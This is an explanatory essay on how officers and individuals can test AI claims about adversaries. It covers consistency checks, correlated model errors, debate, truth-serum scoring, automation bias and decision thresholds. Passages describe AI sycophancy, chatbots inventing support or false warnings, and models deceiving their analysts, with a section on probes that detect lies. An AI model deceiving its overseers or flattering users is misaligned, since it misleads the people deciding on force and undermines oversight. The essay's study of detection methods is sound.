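A chatbot that gives the same answer in every new conversation may be repeating a mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens in a system that answers each medical exam question eight times. With the small model Qwen3-8B, all eight first answers agreed on 59% of the questions in one test, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

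The researchers then used a program to search for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer, show them to the model and ask it to answer again. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and only 3.3% to 5.5% of its right answers.

Suppose that 13.4% of unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. If an answer changes, the chance that the original was wrong rises to about 44%. If it stays the same, the chance falls only to about 11%. A change is therefore a good reason to doubt the original answer, but the lack of one adds little confidence. The challenge should also consist of evidence, because a sycophantic chatbot may abandon a right answer if an officer merely says "I don't believe you".

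The staff can also ask the AI for its reasons in each new conversation. If it always puts the battalion in the third valley but cites a photograph the first time, a phone call the second and a fuel delivery the third, it may be inventing support for an answer it would have given anyway. Wang and colleagues used a similar comparison of reasons as one of their warning signs.

Questions with a false premise are usually known-answer questions, because the person asking has to know that the premise is false. But the staff can avoid this by asking two questions whose premises can't both be true:

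- "At what time on Monday night did the battalion leave the third valley?"
- "Why did the battalion stay in the third valley on Monday night?"

The staff asks the two questions in separate conversations. If the AI gives a time in one and a reason in the other, it has accepted at least one false premise, and the staff can tell this without knowing where the battalion was. A good answer to either question would begin by saying that the evidence shows nothing about Monday night.

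A private individual can do the same with a chatbot that has warned them about a former colleague. They could ask it in one new conversation why the colleague is still following them, and in another why he has stopped. If the chatbot explains both, it has made up at least one of the explanations.

An AI with a false record can pass this test too. If the database wrongly showed the battalion still in the third valley on Tuesday, the AI would reject the question about when the battalion left, as its records implied it should, and would give the same wrong location every time.

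### Why nine models can be worth two

A staff that distrusts one AI may ask several others and accept the majority's answer. This works very well if the models err independently. If nine such models are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Now suppose that on 20% of questions a false report leads all nine models to the wrong answer, and that on the rest each model is right 87.5% of the time. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. Adding more models can't raise this above 80%, because the same false report would mislead them too.

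Real models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

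Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a group of models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6.

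The majority answer of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test counted as correct whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

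Ambiguity is less likely to explain the results on legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one to believe.

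Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. But part of that correlation comes from the outcome all three share, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

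Some evidence favors asking several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can select correct answers better than a model trained to grade each step of the reasoning. The decisive condition in its analysis is that the models' errors have little correlation.

Disagreement between models is useful even when their errors are correlated. If one model puts the battalion in the third valley and another in the fourth, at least one is wrong, and an officer knows to check what each of them read. Nine models that all read Monday's photograph will probably agree on the third valley, so the staff can make agreement more informative by giving the models different evidence, such as only photographs to one and only intercepted calls to another.

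### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two models defend opposite answers, and a judge who lacks their knowledge decides which is right. One model would argue that the battalion is in the third valley, and the other would look for weaknesses in that claim. They hoped that a false argument would be easier to expose than to defend.

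*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 507 people. In the main one, participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants had a single AI adviser instead, which defended the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the rest. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

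The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than choosing between the two statements at random. The people who read debates also started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that debate improved people's accuracy, by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%.

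Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. In one of Carro and colleagues' comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for such differences. In its version of debate, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only from the first model, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five combinations of models tested and made almost no difference in the other two.

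Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the combinations where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but checking the critic's claims makes sense for human judges too. If the critic says the photograph of the battalion is from Monday morning, the officer should open it and look at the date.

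Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference in these experiments, so a commander in a hurry could ask for one independent critique instead of a long argument.

Commanders often can't see all the files, so debate may be more useful to them than to the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, who could see the whole problem. Carro and colleagues recount that in earlier experiments debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, because they brought out evidence from it. When the debaters had no extra information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

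But the files on the tank battalion, unlike the hidden texts in those experiments, don't contain the answer. A good critic could point out that the photograph is old, which would at least make the commander less confident. If somebody had entered the photograph under Tuesday's date by mistake, the critic would have no reason to object, and the commander would probably accept the false claim.

### Scoring answers without knowing the truth

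Peer prediction scores each source by how well its answer helps to predict what other sources say, rather than by comparing the answer with the facts. Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a second source answering "the fourth valley". After the first source's answer is added, the model's estimate rises to 70%, and the second source does give that answer. The first source scores the natural logarithm of 0.7 divided by 0.4, or about 0.56 points. A source whose answer is unrelated to the evidence has an expected score of zero, because its answer doesn't improve the prediction.

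*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies this to language models. One model predicts a second model's answer, first without seeing a third model's answer and then after seeing it. The method scores the third model by how much this changes the probability that the first model gives to the second model's answer.

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec published a related method called the **Bayesian truth serum**. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

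Suppose ten AI systems with different data must say whether the battalion is in the third or the fourth valley.

| Answer | Systems that give it | Share they expect to say "third" | Share they expect to say "fourth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third valley | 6 | 80% | 20% |
| Fourth valley | 4 | 70% | 30% |

A majority vote would pick the third valley. Prelec's method first averages the predictions for each answer (using the geometric mean, which comes from averaging logarithms). The average prediction is about 75.8% for "third" and 23.5% for "fourth". The score for each answer is then:

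information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

For the third valley this is ln(0.60 / 0.758), or −0.23. For the fourth it is ln(0.40 / 0.235), or 0.53. "Fourth" wins because it is more common than the systems predicted. The six systems that have only the old photograph predict that few others will disagree with them, while the four that have information about the move correctly predict that most of the others lack it.

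Each respondent also gets a score for the quality of its predictions. For two answers it is:

prediction score = 0.6 × ln(predicted share of "third" / 0.6) + 0.4 × ln(predicted share of "fourth" / 0.4)

This gives −0.10 to the systems that answered "third" and −0.02 to those that answered "fourth". The totals are about −0.34 and 0.51, and calculating them didn't require checking either valley.

Under Prelec's assumptions, a respondent who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Prelec assumes a very large group whose members start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Ten copies of one chatbot with the same files don't meet this condition. An AI also has no incentive to score well unless developers train it on the score. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes such training, using Prelec's formula on groups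 of 64 responses to reward a model for honest answers over flattering ones.

Even if every respondent is honest, the method can reward a false answer. Suppose the battalion never moved, and the adversary planted a report of its departure that only four of the ten systems could read. Those four would sincerely answer "fourth" and correctly expect most of the others to say "third". Their scores would be the same as before.

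### Looking for signs of a lie

If the listener suspects an AI has the right information but is stating something else, the easiest test is to ask whether it lied. A dishonest AI may deny it, but confessions can be unreliable too. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four kinds of behavior, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to behave in those ways. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. The paper counted all of these as false confessions, but some may have been accurate, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations.

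Researchers can also look inside the model. As it writes an answer, it produces long lists of numbers internally, and a small program called a probe can learn which patterns in them tend to go with lies. This requires access to those numbers, which the developer has and anyone can get if the model is open. Users of a commercial chatbot app don't have that access.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how to train such probes on four open models. The researchers used statements whose truth was known, such as simple facts, and replies in which the model had followed an instruction to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie only if the model got the statement wrong when told to deceive and right otherwise. They also tried the probes on other kinds of lie, because a probe may learn to recognize the instruction to deceive rather than lies in general.

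Probes can be very accurate in tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues calibrated a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies. It caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies in their tests.

As with the alarms about ships, most of a probe's alarms can be false if lies are rare. If an AI lies to its analysts in one statement out of 1,000, and a probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest statements, only about 9% of the statements it flags will be lies. Such a probe is useful for choosing which statements to examine more closely, but rejecting every statement it flags would be unfair to the AI and risky for the commander. Its error rates may also be higher for statements about hidden enemies, because it hasn't been trained on any.

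Training on known facts also limits what a probe can show. At best, a probe detects a difference between what the model says and what it represents as true. In the experiments, the researchers knew that the model represented the facts correctly because it had given the right answer when it wasn't trying to deceive. Nobody can check this for a hidden battalion. If the battalion was in the third valley on Monday morning but has since moved, even a perfect lie detector would show only that the AI's outdated answer matches what it represents as true.

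## Do people weigh such claims well, and when is one good enough to act on?

An officer who has tested the claim about the tank battalion still has to decide how far to trust it, and people can trust such claims too much or too little. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot missile system mistook allied jets for enemy targets, its operators accepted the error, and three people died. In 1988, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject good advice from one.

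### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on both mistakes, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw an opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The opinion was randomly right or wrong, and the survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

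Participants changed 23% of their answers after hearing an opinion. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. The pattern fits their theory, but the differences are small, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the opinion was wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than chance, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested system.

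When a question has two possible answers and the errors are independent, a person who disagrees with an AI should go with whichever of them is right more often. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the AI has a 63% chance of being right when they disagree, because the odds in its favor are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7. In practice, people seldom know either accuracy rate.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one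 still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, because someone who weighs such claims well should care about testing. But the surveys were three years apart, and cadets may differ from other young people in ways unrelated to their training.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds. That would be severe under-trust, but the figure probably exaggerates the problem. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

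Over-trust was much stronger in a simulated drone mission. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian for 0.65 seconds. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed 58% of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

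The robot's agreement also made participants more confident, by 16 points on average, although it carried no information. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they couldn't discover that its advice was worthless because they never learned which answers were right. An officer with a record of how the AI had answered questions with known answers could detect such a problem.

An AI's answer can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for accuracy. Higher payments led participants to say "I don't know" more often, though still less often than people without AI advice. Higher payments also improved accuracy, because participants overrode the AI more often. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) instead found that people tended to defer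 more to wrong advice when more was at stake, but the difference was not statistically significant. A commander therefore can't assume that staff will check an AI more carefully just because the decision is important.

### Hurry, and reports that look right

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists relied more on AI advice under time pressure, and wrong advice did more damage. But pathologists working alone were also less accurate when they hurried, and having the AI seemed to offset some of that loss.

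*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. Extra time can help people see why good advice is right as well as why bad advice is wrong, so this isn't necessarily a contradiction. The paper also describes an experiment in which people under time pressure worked faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. But an intelligence officer who sees the AI's answer first never records an independent opinion to compare with it.

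People's trust also depends on how an answer is presented. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but trusted answers less when they checked the citations. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) also found that links increased trust, even when they were wrong or invented. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, mostly when it was wrong.

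*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it.

None of these experiments tested the standard layout of an intelligence report, so the evidence on its effect is indirect. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* explains why that layout could mislead. A human analyst who writes "we assess with moderate confidence" has usually graded the sources and can answer questions about them, but a chatbot can produce the same phrase when no one has graded anything. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's own journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The false report about the Chinese ship also sounded authoritative.

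### Grading the source and the information separately

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War to address part of this problem. The code, which NATO still uses, rates each report's source with a letter and its information with a number.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
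| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An improbable story from an excellent source is A5. A story from a known liar that other sources confirm is E1.

The letter depends on past performance, so a chatbot with a good record on ship positions might deserve a B for a position and an F for a cargo. The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*, by three former intelligence officers, similarly advises asking for an AI's record on the specific task, as with a human source. The officers consider a source who tells you what you want to hear more dangerous than one who lies. For the number, a second chatbot's agreement shouldn't earn a report a 1 if both chatbots read the same file.

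People don't apply the code very consistently. A 1968 study found that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they were not judging the source (the letter) and the information (the number) separately. If the number only repeats the letter, a reader who treats them as two pieces of evidence counts the same judgment twice.

Readers of graded reports have trouble too. In 1975 the researcher Samet gave US Army captains pairs of graded reports and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. He also asked them to put a probability on each grade. In about a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the captain's choice or were tied.

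The wording of the question can reverse a reader's preference. When 74 Canadian and British analysts compared information rated A5 (reliable source, improbable information) with information rated E1 (unreliable source, confirmed information), they thought the E1 information more likely to be accurate but the A5 information more trustworthy. Mandel and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Later experiments with these 74 analysts and 175 members of the public didn't confirm that finding, which may have come from how the researchers measured consistency.

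The code still helps readers notice when a polished report rests on an unknown source. "F6" on the front page of the ship report would have shown readers that nobody could yet judge either the chatbot's reliability or its claim. But the code doesn't produce a probability, and someone has to assign the grades honestly.

### Nine standards and a scorecard

American intelligence agencies also have rules about what an analytic report should contain. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the ODNI directive that defines words such as "likely", sets nine standards of analytic tradecraft. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts them to AI. The table turns each standard into a question about a claim that a ship is carrying centrifuge parts.

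| Standard | Question about the AI's claim |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Which documents support it, and how good are they? |
| Uncertainty | How likely is it, and what is the doubt about? |
| Distinguishing | What do the documents state, and what did the AI infer? |
| Alternatives | What else could explain the evidence? |
| Relevance | Does it help with the decision the commander faces? |
| Logic | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? |
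| Consistency | Does it differ from earlier reports, and why? |
| Accuracy | Is it clear enough to prove right or wrong? |
| Visuals | Would a map or picture make it clearer? |

These questions are worth asking, but one person's answers don't reliably grade a report. In one experiment, fifteen trained raters used criteria based on the directive to score 64 reports on invented problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, but averages across several raters were much more reliable. The researchers recommended using at least three raters.

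The scorecard, called MAST, gives an AI system from 0 to 3 points on each standard. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested whether systems that score well also help people decide well. For each of two systems, they built one version designed to score high and another designed to score low. For example, the high-scoring version of a face-matching system displayed the AI's confidence and offered further details.

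Airport security officers used the face-matching system to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with 73 officers using each version. Those with the high-scoring version reported more trust in it on one of two questionnaires. They took about two seconds longer per decision than the others. Their accuracy was 77%, compared with 75% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

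In the other test, 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used a text-summarizing system to find a terrorist plot hidden in news about an invented city. Users of the high-scoring version rated its accuracy 3.18 out of 4, while users of the low-scoring version rated theirs 1.92. Yet the written reports from users of the high-scoring version scored 2.82 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for the other group. With so few analysts, this doesn't show that the high-scoring version's features did harm.

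In the 2024 test, people trusted the system more, at least on some measures, but made no better decisions. This is a serious weakness in a scorecard for claims about an adversary. The face-matching program was right only about 56% of the time on the hardest photographs, and a display that makes people trust such a program more could easily make their decisions worse. An agency can use MAST to find out what information a system leaves out, but to learn how often the system is right, it needs to test it on questions with known answers.

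### What British decision-makers wanted

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) studied how people who receive AI-based intelligence judge it. The research center CETaS did the study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups, and ran an exercise in which senior officials responded to AI-based intelligence in an imaginary crisis.

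Decision-makers were more willing to trust an AI to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They also trusted its findings more when sources that didn't use AI supported them. Both preferences make sense, because intentions are harder to establish than locations and a human source is less likely to share an AI's errors. But the decision-makers' technical knowledge varied greatly, and they wanted strong assurance about a system before basing an important decision on it.

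The study recommended standard wording for the limitations of AI, training for analysts and decision-makers, short expert briefings before major decisions, and a formal program to accredit AI systems. Progress on training seems to have been slow. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (June 2026) offered analysts an introduction to interpreting and evaluating AI outputs because most of them still received little training in either.

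### The threshold for action

People will rarely be certain of a claim, however carefully they weigh it. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false claim and how much from ignoring a true one. Let F and M be these two harms, each measured relative to the outcome of the right choice, and let p be the probability that the claim is true.

Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring the claim is a mistake only if it is true, so that costs p × M. Acting is better when:

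(1 − p) × F < p × M

F < p × (F + M)

p > F / (F + M)

If acting on a false claim is nine times as harmful as ignoring a true one, acting is justified only when the claim is at least 90% likely to be true (9 / (9 + 1)). This ratio varies between actions, so a claim that is good enough for one can be far too weak for another.

| F compared with M | Threshold | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times as large | 99% | Sinking a foreign ship |
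| 9 times as large | 90% | Boarding it by force |
| Equal | 50% | Moving a patrol from one valley to another |
| One-ninth as large | 10% | Sending an aircraft to look |
| One ninety-ninth as large | 1% | Moving people into shelters |

In the earlier example of an AI that examines every ship on a route, an alarm raised the chance of weapons from 1% to 15%. That is high enough to send an aircraft but far too low to board. To justify an action, the evidence must raise the odds of the claim above F / M, which is 9 for boarding. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, boarding therefore needs a likelihood ratio of more than 9 × 99, or 891. One alarm has a ratio of 18, and two independent alarms together have a ratio of only 324.

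The p in the formula is the listener's own estimate. If an AI states 95% confidence but only 80% of such claims have turned out to be true, the claim doesn't reach a 90% threshold.

Nobody can say exactly how much harm a conflict with China would do, but a rough range is often enough to decide whether to act. If officers think F is between 5 and 20 times M, the threshold is between 83% and 95%, so they should not act on a claim with a 60% chance of being true but can act on one with a 99% chance. The law of war separately requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, even when the claim passes the threshold.

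### A reversible step, or one more check

The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but there is usually an option in between. Suppose boarding the ship causes a loss of 900 units if the claim is false, and ignoring the ship causes a loss of 100 if the claim is true. Officers could also follow the ship at a distance. The loss is then 5 units if the ship is harmless and 20 if it carries weapons, because it might still get away. The table gives the expected loss for each choice, with the lowest in bold.

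| Probability that the claim is true | Ignore | Follow | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **3** | 5.5 | 873 |
| 15% | 15 | **7.3** | 765 |
| 92% | 92 | **18.8** | 72 |
| 99% | 99 | 19.9 | **9** |

Following the ship is the best choice whenever the probability is between about 6% and 98%. Having this reversible option makes it reasonable to respond to quite weak claims, but it also raises the threshold for boarding from 90% to about 98%. Officers who consider only whether to board would board at 92%, when following the ship would be much safer.

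Some steps are harder to reverse than they look. Aircraft can return to base, but an adversary who sees them take off may already have responded.

A further check can be worthwhile even when a claim is above the threshold. Suppose officers can't follow the ship, and the claim has a 92% chance of being true. A specialist can examine the cargo documents, at a cost of 10 units in delay. The specialist confirms 95% of true claims and mistakenly confirms 10% of false ones, and officers will board only if the claim is confirmed. The expected cost is:

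10 + (0.92 × 0.05 × 100) + (0.08 × 0.10 × 900) = 21.8

Boarding immediately would have an expected loss of 72. At 99%, the expected loss would fall to 9, which is less than the loss from the delay alone, so the officers should board without waiting.

A check has no value for the decision if the officers would do the same thing whatever it showed.

A private person can use the same reasoning without numbers. When Adam Hourican's chatbot warned him about killers, locking the door would have done little harm if the warning was false, but smashing the window of a stranger's van would have done a lot. If a chatbot keeps giving warnings, even someone who takes only cautious steps can suffer weeks of fear and lost sleep from believing it.

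### The rules in late 2026

Published rules cover how to describe sources and train people in more detail than how to verify an AI's claim. Directive 203 applies to intelligence reports however analysts produce them, and it requires each agency to evaluate its reports against the directive's standards. But the version that ODNI publishes was signed in January 2022, before ChatGPT came out. McMahon (2024) called for an update to cover AI.

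A separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, covers the agencies' use of AI but refers readers to Directive 203 for analytic bias. Federal News Network reports that US standards for open-source intelligence cover how to cite AI-generated reporting. With such a citation, readers of the ship report would at least have known that a chatbot was involved.

Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that ODNI was developing further policy and standards to speed up adoption. How to validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to attach to it are still among the open questions in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

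Military rules concentrate on human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. A political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed as of October 2024 urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias, according to Kahn and colleagues. A 2025 draft text from a United Nations expert group also calls for measures against this bias. None of these published rules sets a maximum error rate for an AI's claim about an adversary or a minimum number of independent sources to support it, though secret rules may be stricter.

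The experiments on over-trust suggest that requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that the person approving will check the AI's claim. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026.

### Speed or more checking

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to want speed. The CIA has already used AI to produce a report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Its deputy director expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years and considers the technology vital for staying ahead of China. Kahn and colleagues note that Maven let 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

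Refusing to use AI also has risks. Hughes and colleagues warn that analysts without it may miss patterns in the huge volume of material they receive. An article in The Cipher Brief calls analysis useless if it arrives too late for the decision.

The case for more checking is strongest when a mistake would kill people or start a war, and when waiting would do little harm. Both sides can put their argument in terms of the threshold, because the harm from delay is one of the drawbacks of checking. An hour-long check may do as much harm as ignoring the claim if a launcher will move in ten minutes, but it may do almost none if the claim is about a building.

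Staff can also do much of the checking before a crisis. They can measure an AI's error rates, agree on how probable a claim must be to justify each kind of action, and review old target records. During a crisis, they can then save the slow checks for claims that could lead to irreversible action. The school in Minab had been there for years, so planners would have lost very little by leaving it off the first day's target list until someone had looked at a recent photograph.
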